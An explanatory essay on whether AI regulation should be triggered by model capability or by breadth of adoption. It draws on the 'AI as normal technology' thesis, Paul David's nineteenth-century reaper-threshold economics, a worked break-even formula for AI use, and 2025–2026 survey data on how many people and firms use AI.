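# Regulating AI by how widely it is used or by how capable it is

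## What an AI system can do and who gains from using it

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, permits and official standards that govern how people build and use AI systems. Every such rule needs some fact to bring it into force, and two approaches differ over what that fact should be. Under the first, regulators monitor frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and act when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Supporters of the second approach think the important moment comes later, when an average person or firm gains economically from using a capable system, and that regulation can slow, speed up or steer the spread of use.

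A related dispute is whether to regulate AI models or their uses, a question the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, considers central to frontier AI policy. Advocates of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment. Advocates of rules on models reply that their approach puts the compliance work on developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they see fit, which should help it spread. This dispute overlaps with the one over capability and breadth of use, but they are separate. A rule on AI in hiring can apply to the first employer who tries it, whereas someone concerned with breadth of use wants to know how many employers have adopted it, how quickly, and whether they benefit.

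### From a new method to wide use

The fullest account of why use matters is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In it, Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control of them. They separate four things that people often treat as one when they discuss "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and are used to run chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods, such as a code editor with a built-in language model. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion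 is the spread of adoption through a society, which may require changes to firms, laws and social norms if the technology is disruptive.

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which have the same title as the essay, give a separate measure for each stage and list the factors that slow it. The table combines the slides with the essay.

| Stage | Who does what | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
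|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods | Benchmarks, the standard tests of models | Hardware, cost, crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers build products | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals | Unreliability, the need to learn from real use |
| Adoption | People and firms begin to use the products | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
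| Diffusion | Use spreads and organisations change around it | Economic indicators | Reorganisation of firms, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on the limits on invention. They say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the technology further. That loop took more than two decades because each version had to prove itself before a much larger fleet could safely go on the road. Products also need a lot of tacit knowledge that no organisation has written down.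 This is why Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in test scores as a guide to usefulness. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

Adoption then depends on how quickly people change their habits. A company can release a product worldwide in a day, but people still have to find out what it is good for and where it fails. One study that the essay cites found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. Caution slows adoption further where errors can hurt someone. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.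 The inputs in those tests included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

The standard precedent for diffusion is the electric factory. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first central generating station and a visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rebuilt the plant around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The weakness of the precedent is that people had to do all of this reorganising, which took decades, whereas AI may be able to help with it.

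### Two thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, or a stand-in for it such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), at which rules begin to apply. An adoption threshold is the point at which the benefits of using a system begin to outweigh the expense and effort for a particular person or firm. Whether a model exceeds a capability threshold doesn't depend on who uses it, but the same system may be worth its price to a bank and not to a bakery at the same time. An adoption threshold can also be reached without any change in the model if the price falls, someone builds a better product around it, or a regulator removes a form that users had to fill in.

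Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic developed in 2026, passed a threshold for capability well before one for how widely it was used. *AI #162*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the release, described it as large and so expensive to run that the cost was plausibly holding the release back. Only people working in cybersecurity had access. A draft description of the model reported dramatically higher scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The White House then intervened in its release because, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the model appeared to have capabilities that bear on national security. No law gave officials the power to block the release or set a capability level at which they should, so they were in effect applying an unwritten threshold. A bookkeeper in a small firm could not get the model, and it would probably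 have been too expensive to be worth using for routine work. A security team defending a large network may already have gained far more from it than it cost to run.

The case is imperfect, since being refused a product differs from finding it too expensive. A more ordinary example isolates the effort required of the user. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis. Use rose sharply after GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose the model automatically. It seems people had stayed away largely because they had to know that a better option existed and when to pick it. Some of them would surely have gained by switching earlier, so a count of users can understate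 how many people a system would already benefit.

### Three claims that can come apart

The view that regulation should look to use has no single author. It joins three claims, and few people hold all of them in the same form:

1. Social effects follow the use of AI more closely than they follow the ability of the best models.
2. Use spreads slowly enough for institutions to respond.
3. Regulation can change the speed and direction of that spread at an acceptable cost.

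Narayanan and Kapoor state without qualification that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability brings sudden effects, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most tasks. They base this on a distinction between capability, which belongs to the system, and power, the ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do.

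The AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws a similar conclusion from everyday observation. In 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that AI had barely affected most people's family life, food or transport, but that in knowledge work, roughly half of the US economy, it was or soon would be as fundamental as electricity. He sees this as a reason to keep developing the technology and to work hard to spread its benefits.

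The best recent evidence comes from programmers. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, increased the number of lines of code eight-fold but the number of software releases by only 30%. People still had to spend time deciding what to build and answering for what was released. The agents' ability alone was therefore a poor guide to their effect. But the essay also says that programmers adopted these tools exceptionally fast, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that use spreads slowly. It suggests that even counting users would have overstated the effect.

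People who agree about much else disagree widely about how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and Lambert speaks of the first half-decade of a fifty-year process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast." Individual programmers and start-ups take up Anthropic's coding tool many months before a large food company does, because the company's lawyers and its security and compliance staff must approve it first. Amodei sells the product, but the revenue figures he gave are hard to reconcile with a fifty-year timetable: about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

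Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects this explanation entirely and argues that slow diffusion is an excuse for models that still lack the abilities most jobs need. Skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, he says, and a truly human-level AI would fit in even more easily, because it could read a firm's entire internal correspondence in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already performed well. If he is right, the systems that matter most would reach the threshold for wide use soon after the one for capability, and a government that waited for signs of wide use would have very little time to act.

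The survey figures do not settle this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of organisations make some use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, so the number of people who have tried one is a poor measure of how many hours they use it or what they use it for. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it leaves open how quickly hours of use are growing. In their original essay, they also concede that adoption could in principle outpace regulators, and they name the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to watch. As of 2025, they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

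Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff" and give examples of rules that sped up diffusion. The ESIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States, which helped people trust online commerce. When the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. The essay does not estimate how much of that growth would have happened anyway. It also describes rules that would do damage. One such rule would label all of insurance or hiring "high-risk", even though some tasks in those fields only involve reading scanned text. Another would make developers answer for risks that only a deployer (the person or organisation that puts a system to use) can see.

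None of this is a case for slowing adoption in general. Narayanan's advice to governments at the World Bank was "Promote diffusion, not innovation". He and Kapoor do defend restraints in particular places. In their essay on software engineers, they argue that norms, law and policy that keep people accountable for what AI does are a more resilient way to control the speed of its effects than slowing the growth of capabilities. Holding back adoption to protect jobs, or to learn about harms first, would need further arguments, which they do not supply. The Carnegie Endowment warns that rules on uses can also be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much more so.

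A reader can therefore accept one part of the view and reject another. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly, as a normal technology would, but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and agreed that the two questions need different arguments. Their case on jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm no matter who holds the capability.

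The main objection to regulating AI by how widely it is used is that rules that wait until ordinary people and firms gain from a system could come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. In some scenarios, such as the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets against their essay, a developer builds a superhuman system in relative isolation inside a laboratory. The important period would then be the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, when a society can build defences.

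## How an adoption threshold is calculated, from mechanical reapers to AI

How long a society has to prepare for wide use of an AI system depends partly on when ordinary users find it worth having. In 1966, the economist Paul David calculated the equivalent point for the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cuts grain. Guinnane and Wright, in *Paul Allen David*, describe him as an early practitioner of economic history based on explicit models and statistics.

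Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated working reapers in 1833 and 1834, but American farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. The delay is odd because, according to a Macmillan history textbook, a reaper costing $100 to $150 cut twelve acres a day, while a farmer cutting by hand managed two or three. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), the traditional explanation for the eventual boom was that the Crimean War held back Russian grain and drove up the price of wheat. David argued that most farms had been too small to make a reaper worth buying.

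### The acreage at which a reaper paid

A reaper cost its owner the same each year whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, while the wages it saved grew with every acre. It therefore paid only on farms above a certain size. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, sets out David's calculation, which in words is:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

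yearly cost = purchase price × (d + ½r)

Here d is the share of the machine's value lost to wear each year and r is the interest rate. The interest rate is halved because, when a machine loses value steadily, the farmer has on average half of its purchase price invested in it over its life. A $130 reaper that lasts ten years, bought when interest is 6%, costs $16.90 a year. If it saves 50 cents of wages per acre (an invented figure), the threshold is about 34 acres. If wages rise by a quarter, the threshold falls to 27 acres, even though the machine is the same.

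David put the threshold for adopting a reaper at 46 acres of grain at the beginning of the 1850s, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a study of reapers in the eastern United States. Between 1849 and 1853, the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage. Over the next four years, the gap shrank to 5 acres. Railway building had increased the demand for workers in the Midwest, so wages rose relative to the price of reapers, which lowered the threshold. Farms were also growing, but David thought this mattered less.

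This was a new kind of explanation for slow adoption. Edwin Mansfield, an economist who studied industrial inventions in the 1960s, had assumed that news of an invention spreads from users to non-users like an infection, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. David assumed instead that every farmer already knew everything relevant. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David 2003) explains that he did not think this was realistic, but it let him show that adoption could take decades even without ignorance. Government demonstrations and advice can help people who haven't heard that a machine is profitable, but not a farmer who has correctly worked out that it isn't. A graph of adoption over time cannot show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same S-shaped curve.

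### Why the average farm was a poor guide

David compared the threshold with the average farm. Pomfret, who applied the model to Ontario, compared it with the whole range of farm sizes. If f(x) describes how farms are distributed by grain acreage x, and S is the threshold, the share of farms that should own a reaper is the part of the distribution above S:

share of farms with reapers = ∫ f(x) dx, from S upwards

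In an invented example, two villages each have ten farms that grow an average of 25 acres of grain. In the equal village, every farm grows 25 acres. In the unequal village, eight farms grow 10 acres and two grow 85. With the threshold at 46 acres, nobody in the equal village buys a reaper, but two farmers in the unequal village do. If the threshold then falls to 20 acres, all ten farmers in the equal village buy one, while the unequal village still has only two buyers. Predicting adoption from the average farm size would give the wrong number of buyers for the unequal village at both thresholds.

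Pomfret estimated that the threshold in Ontario was slightly under 250 acres in 1860 and 122 acres in 1870. These figures count all of a farm's land, so they are not comparable with David's 46 acres of grain. He then asked how many reapers farmers would have owned in 1870 if one thing, such as the range of farm sizes, had stayed as it was in 1860. He found that better design was the most important cause of the increase. The later "self-rake" reaper, for example, needed one worker instead of two, so it saved more labour on each acre. Larger farms came second, and wages and prices third. David had put wages and prices first, and Pomfret attributes the disagreement to David's use of the average.

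Pomfret also found that the same change in wages could have very different effects at different times. A small fall in the threshold adds almost no adopters while the threshold is far above the size of most farms, but the same fall adds many once the threshold reaches common farm sizes. Sudden growth in users is therefore weak evidence that the technology has suddenly improved.

His estimates closely follow the actual spread of reapers in Ontario, but the match depends partly on the assumed interest rate. His later article, *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (1976), says that no Canadian evidence supports the 6% rate, and that a 5% rate would have moved the estimate from below the census count to above it. The ranking of causes is more reliable, provided that there were many small farms and a few large ones.

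### Small farms that bought early

The American threshold was also uncertain. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, argued that early machines wore out in about five years and that farmers who bought on credit paid far more than the usual interest rate. One manufacturer's terms in 1860 amounted to 29%. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, replaced his own higher figure with one from a critic, Lewis Jones, who found that correcting just two of David's numbers raised the threshold by about 93%, from 46 acres to almost 89. Very few farms were that big, so the boom of the 1850s is harder to explain if each farmer bought a machine for one farm.

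Many farmers shared reapers. In a random sample from the McCormick company's ledgers, Olmstead found that farmers had bought 24% of the reapers jointly in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Others hired a machine or used their own to cut neighbours' grain for a fee, and McCormick claimed in an 1849 advertisement that many buyers had earned back the price in a single year this way. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers. They concluded that local markets in reaping services had sped up adoption, and they questioned whether a threshold for each separate farm was a useful idea.

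Pomfret had considered whether farmers shared reapers and found no record of it in Ontario. He pointed out that the harvest lasted about two weeks, that a reaper weighed over half a ton, and that whoever used it second risked losing overripe grain. These are sensible reasons, but Midwestern farmers shared reapers despite similar obstacles, although the ground there was easier to cross. His samples of farm maps are also inconclusive, because medium and large farms had few neighbours of similar size to share with in York County but more than he expected in Huron County.

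The calculation is still valid despite this criticism, but it has to be done for whoever pays for the reaper. Two neighbours with 25 acres each can together pass a threshold of 46 acres, and a farmer who hires a reaper by the acre needs no minimum acreage. Farmers who owned a reaper also had a reason to plant more grain, so the acreage that seemed to justify the purchase may have been partly a result of it.

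### The same calculation for AI

Someone deciding whether to use an AI system faces a similar choice, except that the system is sometimes wrong. Using it pays when

N[pB − c − (1 − p)L] > F

N is the number of times a year the person would use it, and p is the chance that the result is right. B is the benefit of a right result, and L is the loss from a wrong one. The cost of each use, c, includes the time spent checking the answer. F is the fixed yearly cost of learning to use the system and complying with any rules. The expression in square brackets is the average gain from one use, so the break-even number of uses is F divided by that gain.

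In an invented example, a small firm uses AI to draft contracts. A good draft is worth $20, the system gets 90% of drafts right, each use costs $5, an error costs $40 and the fixed cost is $450 a year. The average gain per draft is (0.9 × $20) − $5 − (0.1 × $40) = $9, so the firm breaks even at 50 drafts a year. If new rules add $900 a year in compliance costs, it breaks even at 150. If an error costs $150 and the other original figures stay the same, the firm loses an average of $2 per draft and can't break even however many drafts it produces.

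The last case shows how capability enters the calculation. There is a minimum accuracy below which a system cannot pay however often someone uses it:

p = (c + L) ÷ (B + L)

In the example, this minimum accuracy is 75% when an error costs $40 and about 91% when it costs $150. A system that is right 90% of the time can therefore be worth using in the $40 job but not in the $150 job. Raising its accuracy to 95% would make it worthwhile in the $150 job from about 70 uses a year, and would lower the break-even point in the $40 job from 50 uses a year to 38.

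People also have to guess these numbers before they decide, and they can guess badly. *The Combine Harvester in Missouri* reports that 39 farmers who owned a combine, a later machine that cuts and threshes grain, put the smallest acreage that would justify owning one at 116 acres on average. Judging by cost records, 70 or 80 acres would have been enough. A farmer with 90 acres who took the owners' advice would have missed a profitable purchase. The chance that a chatbot has misread a contract is harder to measure than acreage, so the errors are probably larger with AI, and they could go in either direction.

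### What each kind of rule changes

Different rules affect different terms. The table starts from the example with a break-even point of 50 uses and makes one change at a time. All the amounts are invented.

| Measure | Term affected | Change | Break-even uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that the user pays for | F rises | $900 more a year | 150 |
| Duty of human review that catches no extra errors | c rises | $4 more per use | 90 |
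| Duty of human review that catches most errors | c and p rise | $4 more per use, 98% right | 46 |
| Liability rule that makes the user pay for more of the harm | L rises | $85 per error instead of $40 | 100 |
| Tax on each use | c rises | $3 more per use | 75 |
| Subsidy for staff training | F falls | $225 less a year | 25 |

Of these measures, only human review can move the threshold either way. Requiring review lowers the number of uses needed if reviewers catch enough mistakes, though a well-informed firm would presumably have arranged it anyway. The case for requiring it is stronger where errors hurt someone else, because the adoption threshold marks where the user gains, which can be well short of where everyone affected gains. Suppose each bad draft costs the firm $40 and its client another $110. The firm still gains $9 on an average draft, but firm and client together lose $2. A liability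 rule that charges the firm the full $150 would end this use, which does more harm than good.

It also matters who pays first. A developer that has to buy a licence may raise its prices to recover the cost, which would raise c for every customer, including those who rarely use the system. If the law instead makes the developer liable for errors, L falls for users while the price probably rises. The final effect depends on how much of the cost the developer can pass on.

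A fixed cost is hardest on moderate users. The $900 licence excludes firms that would use the system between 50 and 150 times a year. A hospital with 10,000 uses would pay only nine cents a use, and a shop with ten uses would not adopt the system even without the licence. To predict how the licence would affect the spread of AI, a regulator would need to know how many firms fall between 50 and 150 uses, which it can't work out from the average firm's use or the total number of users.

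The reaper's history suggests that users can get around such costs by sharing them. AI companies already rent out access to their models, much as farmers with reapers cut their neighbours' grain, so users don't have to pay to train one. What remains in F is mostly the cost of learning, setup and compliance, and users can share some of that too. An accountant who serves thirty shops with ten uses each can spread the $900 licence over 300 uses, but only if the rule lets one licence cover work for many clients. Requiring each shop to get its own licence would recreate the single-farm threshold that Olmstead and Rhode found many farmers avoided.

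In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David concluded from this kind of analysis that policies to speed up or slow down the adoption of a technology can be justified only by detailed study of conditions in each industry. The example supports him, since a change in the cost of an error turned a profitable use into one that could never be profitable.

### The gains that come from reorganising

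The formula treats B as a fixed number, but electricity was worth much more to factories once their owners had rebuilt them. David discussed this in a 1990 article that compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners who switched to electricity used a large motor to turn the same shaft. They saved some fuel but kept the old building and way of working.

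The larger gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story factories and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The change was expensive, and an owner whose old plant had years of service left could reasonably wait. Anyone who had calculated the benefit of electricity from the early installations would have been right about those factories but would have greatly underestimated its eventual value.

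A firm adopting AI could be in the same position. Suppose the contract firm grows to 1,000 drafts a year and could raise the value of a good draft from $20 to $30 by reorganising its work around the system. The reorganisation would be worth an extra $9,000 a year. If it costs $40,000 and takes two years to show any benefit, the firm would recover its money more than six years after starting, though a survey would count it as an AI user the whole time.

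David noted that the prospect of faster innovation can delay adoption, because buyers who expect better equipment soon also expect whatever they buy today to lose its value sooner. A firm might pay monthly for this year's AI model but hesitate to rebuild its business around it.

Rules can affect this later stage in ways the break-even number doesn't reflect. A compliance cost of $900 a year would hardly matter to a firm with 1,000 drafts. A rule that a lawyer must prepare every contract from start to finish might let the firm use AI as a drafting aid but prevent it from dividing the work differently, which is where most of its gain would have come from.

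## Has the average person reached the point where AI pays?

People probably already gain from using a free chatbot for small tasks. They spend only the time it takes to type a question, check the answer and learn which questions are worth asking. The case is weaker for agents, which cost more to run and whose work takes longer to check. It is also weaker for firms. In early 2026, only about one in five US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

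### Falling prices and quick access

Epoch AI, a research group, measures what it costs to reach a fixed score on a test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch's results for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

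The price of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but less than fivefold a year two years later, perhaps because a developer can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. The rate also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another. Some of the fall may be temporary. In a comment on Epoch AI's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide.

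For short tasks, though, the AI company's price is already a small part of the cost of each use. The contract firm in the previous section spent $5 per use and broke even at 50 drafts a year. If 50 cents of that goes to the AI company and the rest pays for someone's time checking the draft, a 13-fold price cut lowers the break-even point only to 48 drafts. If $4 goes to the AI company, as it might for an agent that works a long time on each draft, the same cut lowers it to 36. Cheaper models therefore lower the break-even point more for long agent tasks than for the quick questions that most people ask.

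New abilities also become available fairly soon in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

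These figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The lag also varies by subject. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

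Using data from 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests. Hardly anyone would buy the card to save money, since $2,500 pays for about six million exam answers at GPT-5.6 Luna's price. Running a model at home matters more to people who want privacy, and to regulators, because no company can withdraw the model from its owner's computer or see what the owner does with it.

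### How many people and firms use AI

According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026, of whom more than 50 million paid. That is roughly one in 18. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a later total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Those who don't pay evidently find ChatGPT worth their time, but a free tool can be worth using even if it helps only a little. Nearly half of US adults use chatbots, and Axios notes that they mostly look up information. Search engines already did that for free, so these users gain only as much as chatbots improve on search.

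Surveys of AI at work give figures from 18% to 78% for the same country at about the same time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three US surveys, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines one of them in more detail. The table adds UK figures from *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) and figures for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026).

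| Who is counted | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees, according to senior executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| US workers, generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
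| US workers, generative AI for work every day | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| OECD firms with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20% | Gibson |
| OECD firms with 250 or more employees | 2025 | 52% | Gibson |
| People in OECD countries, generative AI | 2025 | 37% | Gibson |
| UK firms with fewer than 10 employees | 2025 | 24% | Coyle and colleagues |
| UK firms with 250 or more employees | 2025 | 44% | Coyle and colleagues |

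Part of the disagreement comes from counting firms instead of workers. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Because large firms use AI more, weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%.

Weighting firms by their employees, as the executives' survey does, raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting can therefore account for only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and the executives' 78%, though Allen thinks it is the main reason the surveys disagree. The other 46 points must come mostly from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report that their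 firms use AI. About one in ten Census respondents doesn't know whether their firm uses it.

The wording of a survey question can make a large difference to measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the share of manufacturers answering yes was 7.5 percentage points higher, at more than double the old figure. If a regulator had tied a rule to that share, the new question would have pushed it past the threshold.

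Workers also use AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. In 23% of US firms, workers used it for some of their tasks, but only 18% used it in a business function. Either figure alone would miss some of the use.

In all the surveys, most use is light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". It surveyed US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, asking which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but only one occupation in six exceeded 70%, and no task did. In the executives' survey, 35% of respondents used AI for an hour a week or less. Among US firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

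AI adoption among firms has grown slowly in 2026. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts it at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Firms have also become better at predicting their adoption. According to TechInformed's description of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected growth of more than a quarter, but actual growth was 14%. If the forecasts stay this accurate, a government that cares about breadth of use would get about six months' notice of a surge among firms.

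### Why similar people make different choices

If the best models are cheap and easy to get, the initial effort of learning to use them is one likely reason that two people in the same job often make different choices about AI. Bick and colleagues found that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI were also more likely to use it for their other tasks, and that experienced users applied it to more tasks. This fits the idea that people learn on an obvious task and then find further uses with little extra effort. If so, people would keep finding more uses for AI for a while even if the models stopped improving.

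Rules and working conditions also affect how much people use AI. Clerical workers use it less than you'd expect from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy rules and weaker technical skills may be part of the reason. People with a lot of autonomy use it more than expected. They don't need permission, and they may have more reason to finish faster.

Gibson reports that 14% of people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, compared with 68% of those aged 16 to 24. The older group's most common reason for not using it was that they saw no need for it (43%), while 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. This fits Paul David's picture of farmers who knew about reapers and decided against them. But someone who has never used a chatbot for anything difficult is badly placed to judge whether it would help, so some of the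 43% may be wrong.

The gap between large and small firms is harder to interpret, because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. Suppose every employee has a 2% chance of using AI in a way that the employer would report. A firm with 5 employees then has about a 10% chance of reporting AI use, and a firm with 250 has about a 99% chance. The UK figures of 24% and 44% therefore don't show that AI is worth less to someone in a small firm. Large firms can also spread the cost of legal advice and staff training over more uses, which would produce a real gap in the same direction.

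Weak management seems to limit firms' use of AI even as prices fall. Coyle and colleagues used a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics that scores firms on 23 questions about how they solve problems, set targets, track performance, and promote and train staff. They compared firms that used AI in 2023 with firms that thought AI was relevant to them but hadn't tried it. A firm that scored 0.1 higher in 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to be using AI in 2023. The comparison allowed for the firm's size, age, industry, region, productivity and type of ownership.

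The firms' use of AI can't have produced their management scores, because the scores came first. Well-managed firms could still share some other advantage that the survey missed, such as better-educated staff. The data are also old for this subject. Only 8.6% of the firms used AI in 2023, while 75% used cloud computing. The most useful result is probably that management scores were more closely linked to adopting AI than to adopting cloud computing, robots or specialised software. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies workforce readiness as a key factor in Denmark.

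If this is right, paying for small firms' AI subscriptions would do little, because access to AI isn't what they lack. Help with training and reorganisation would do more. Uncertainty about legal and data protection requirements is the only obstacle small firms report in the OECD's figures that regulators directly control.

### What users gain

People can use AI without gaining much from it, so usage alone doesn't show how much they benefit. The largest reported gains come from trials. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a summary of research that a British technology company commissioned, cites studies in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour. Less experienced staff gained the most. In the cited studies, professionals using AI also finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster and to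 a higher standard.

AI probably helps less in ordinary work than in these trials. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that trials use narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt people to use AI and often train them first. At work, people choose when to use it and may pick the wrong task or an inferior model. In one survey he cites, only 36% of workers felt properly trained. The trials are better evidence of what AI can do for someone who uses it well than of what it does for the average user.

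The best evidence for the average user is a regular US survey. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They average the time saved over all employed adults, including those who don't use AI, and estimate it at 1.6% of working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. The later figure is a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week.

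People who use AI save more time than the average across all workers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that users in an earlier round of the survey saved 5.4% of their hours, or just over two hours a week for someone working full-time. In late 2025, the saving across all workers was 2.0% of hours, and 35% of workers used generative AI in a given week. That works out at about 5.7% per user, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. The saving per user had barely changed, so almost all of the growth in total time saved came from more people using AI.

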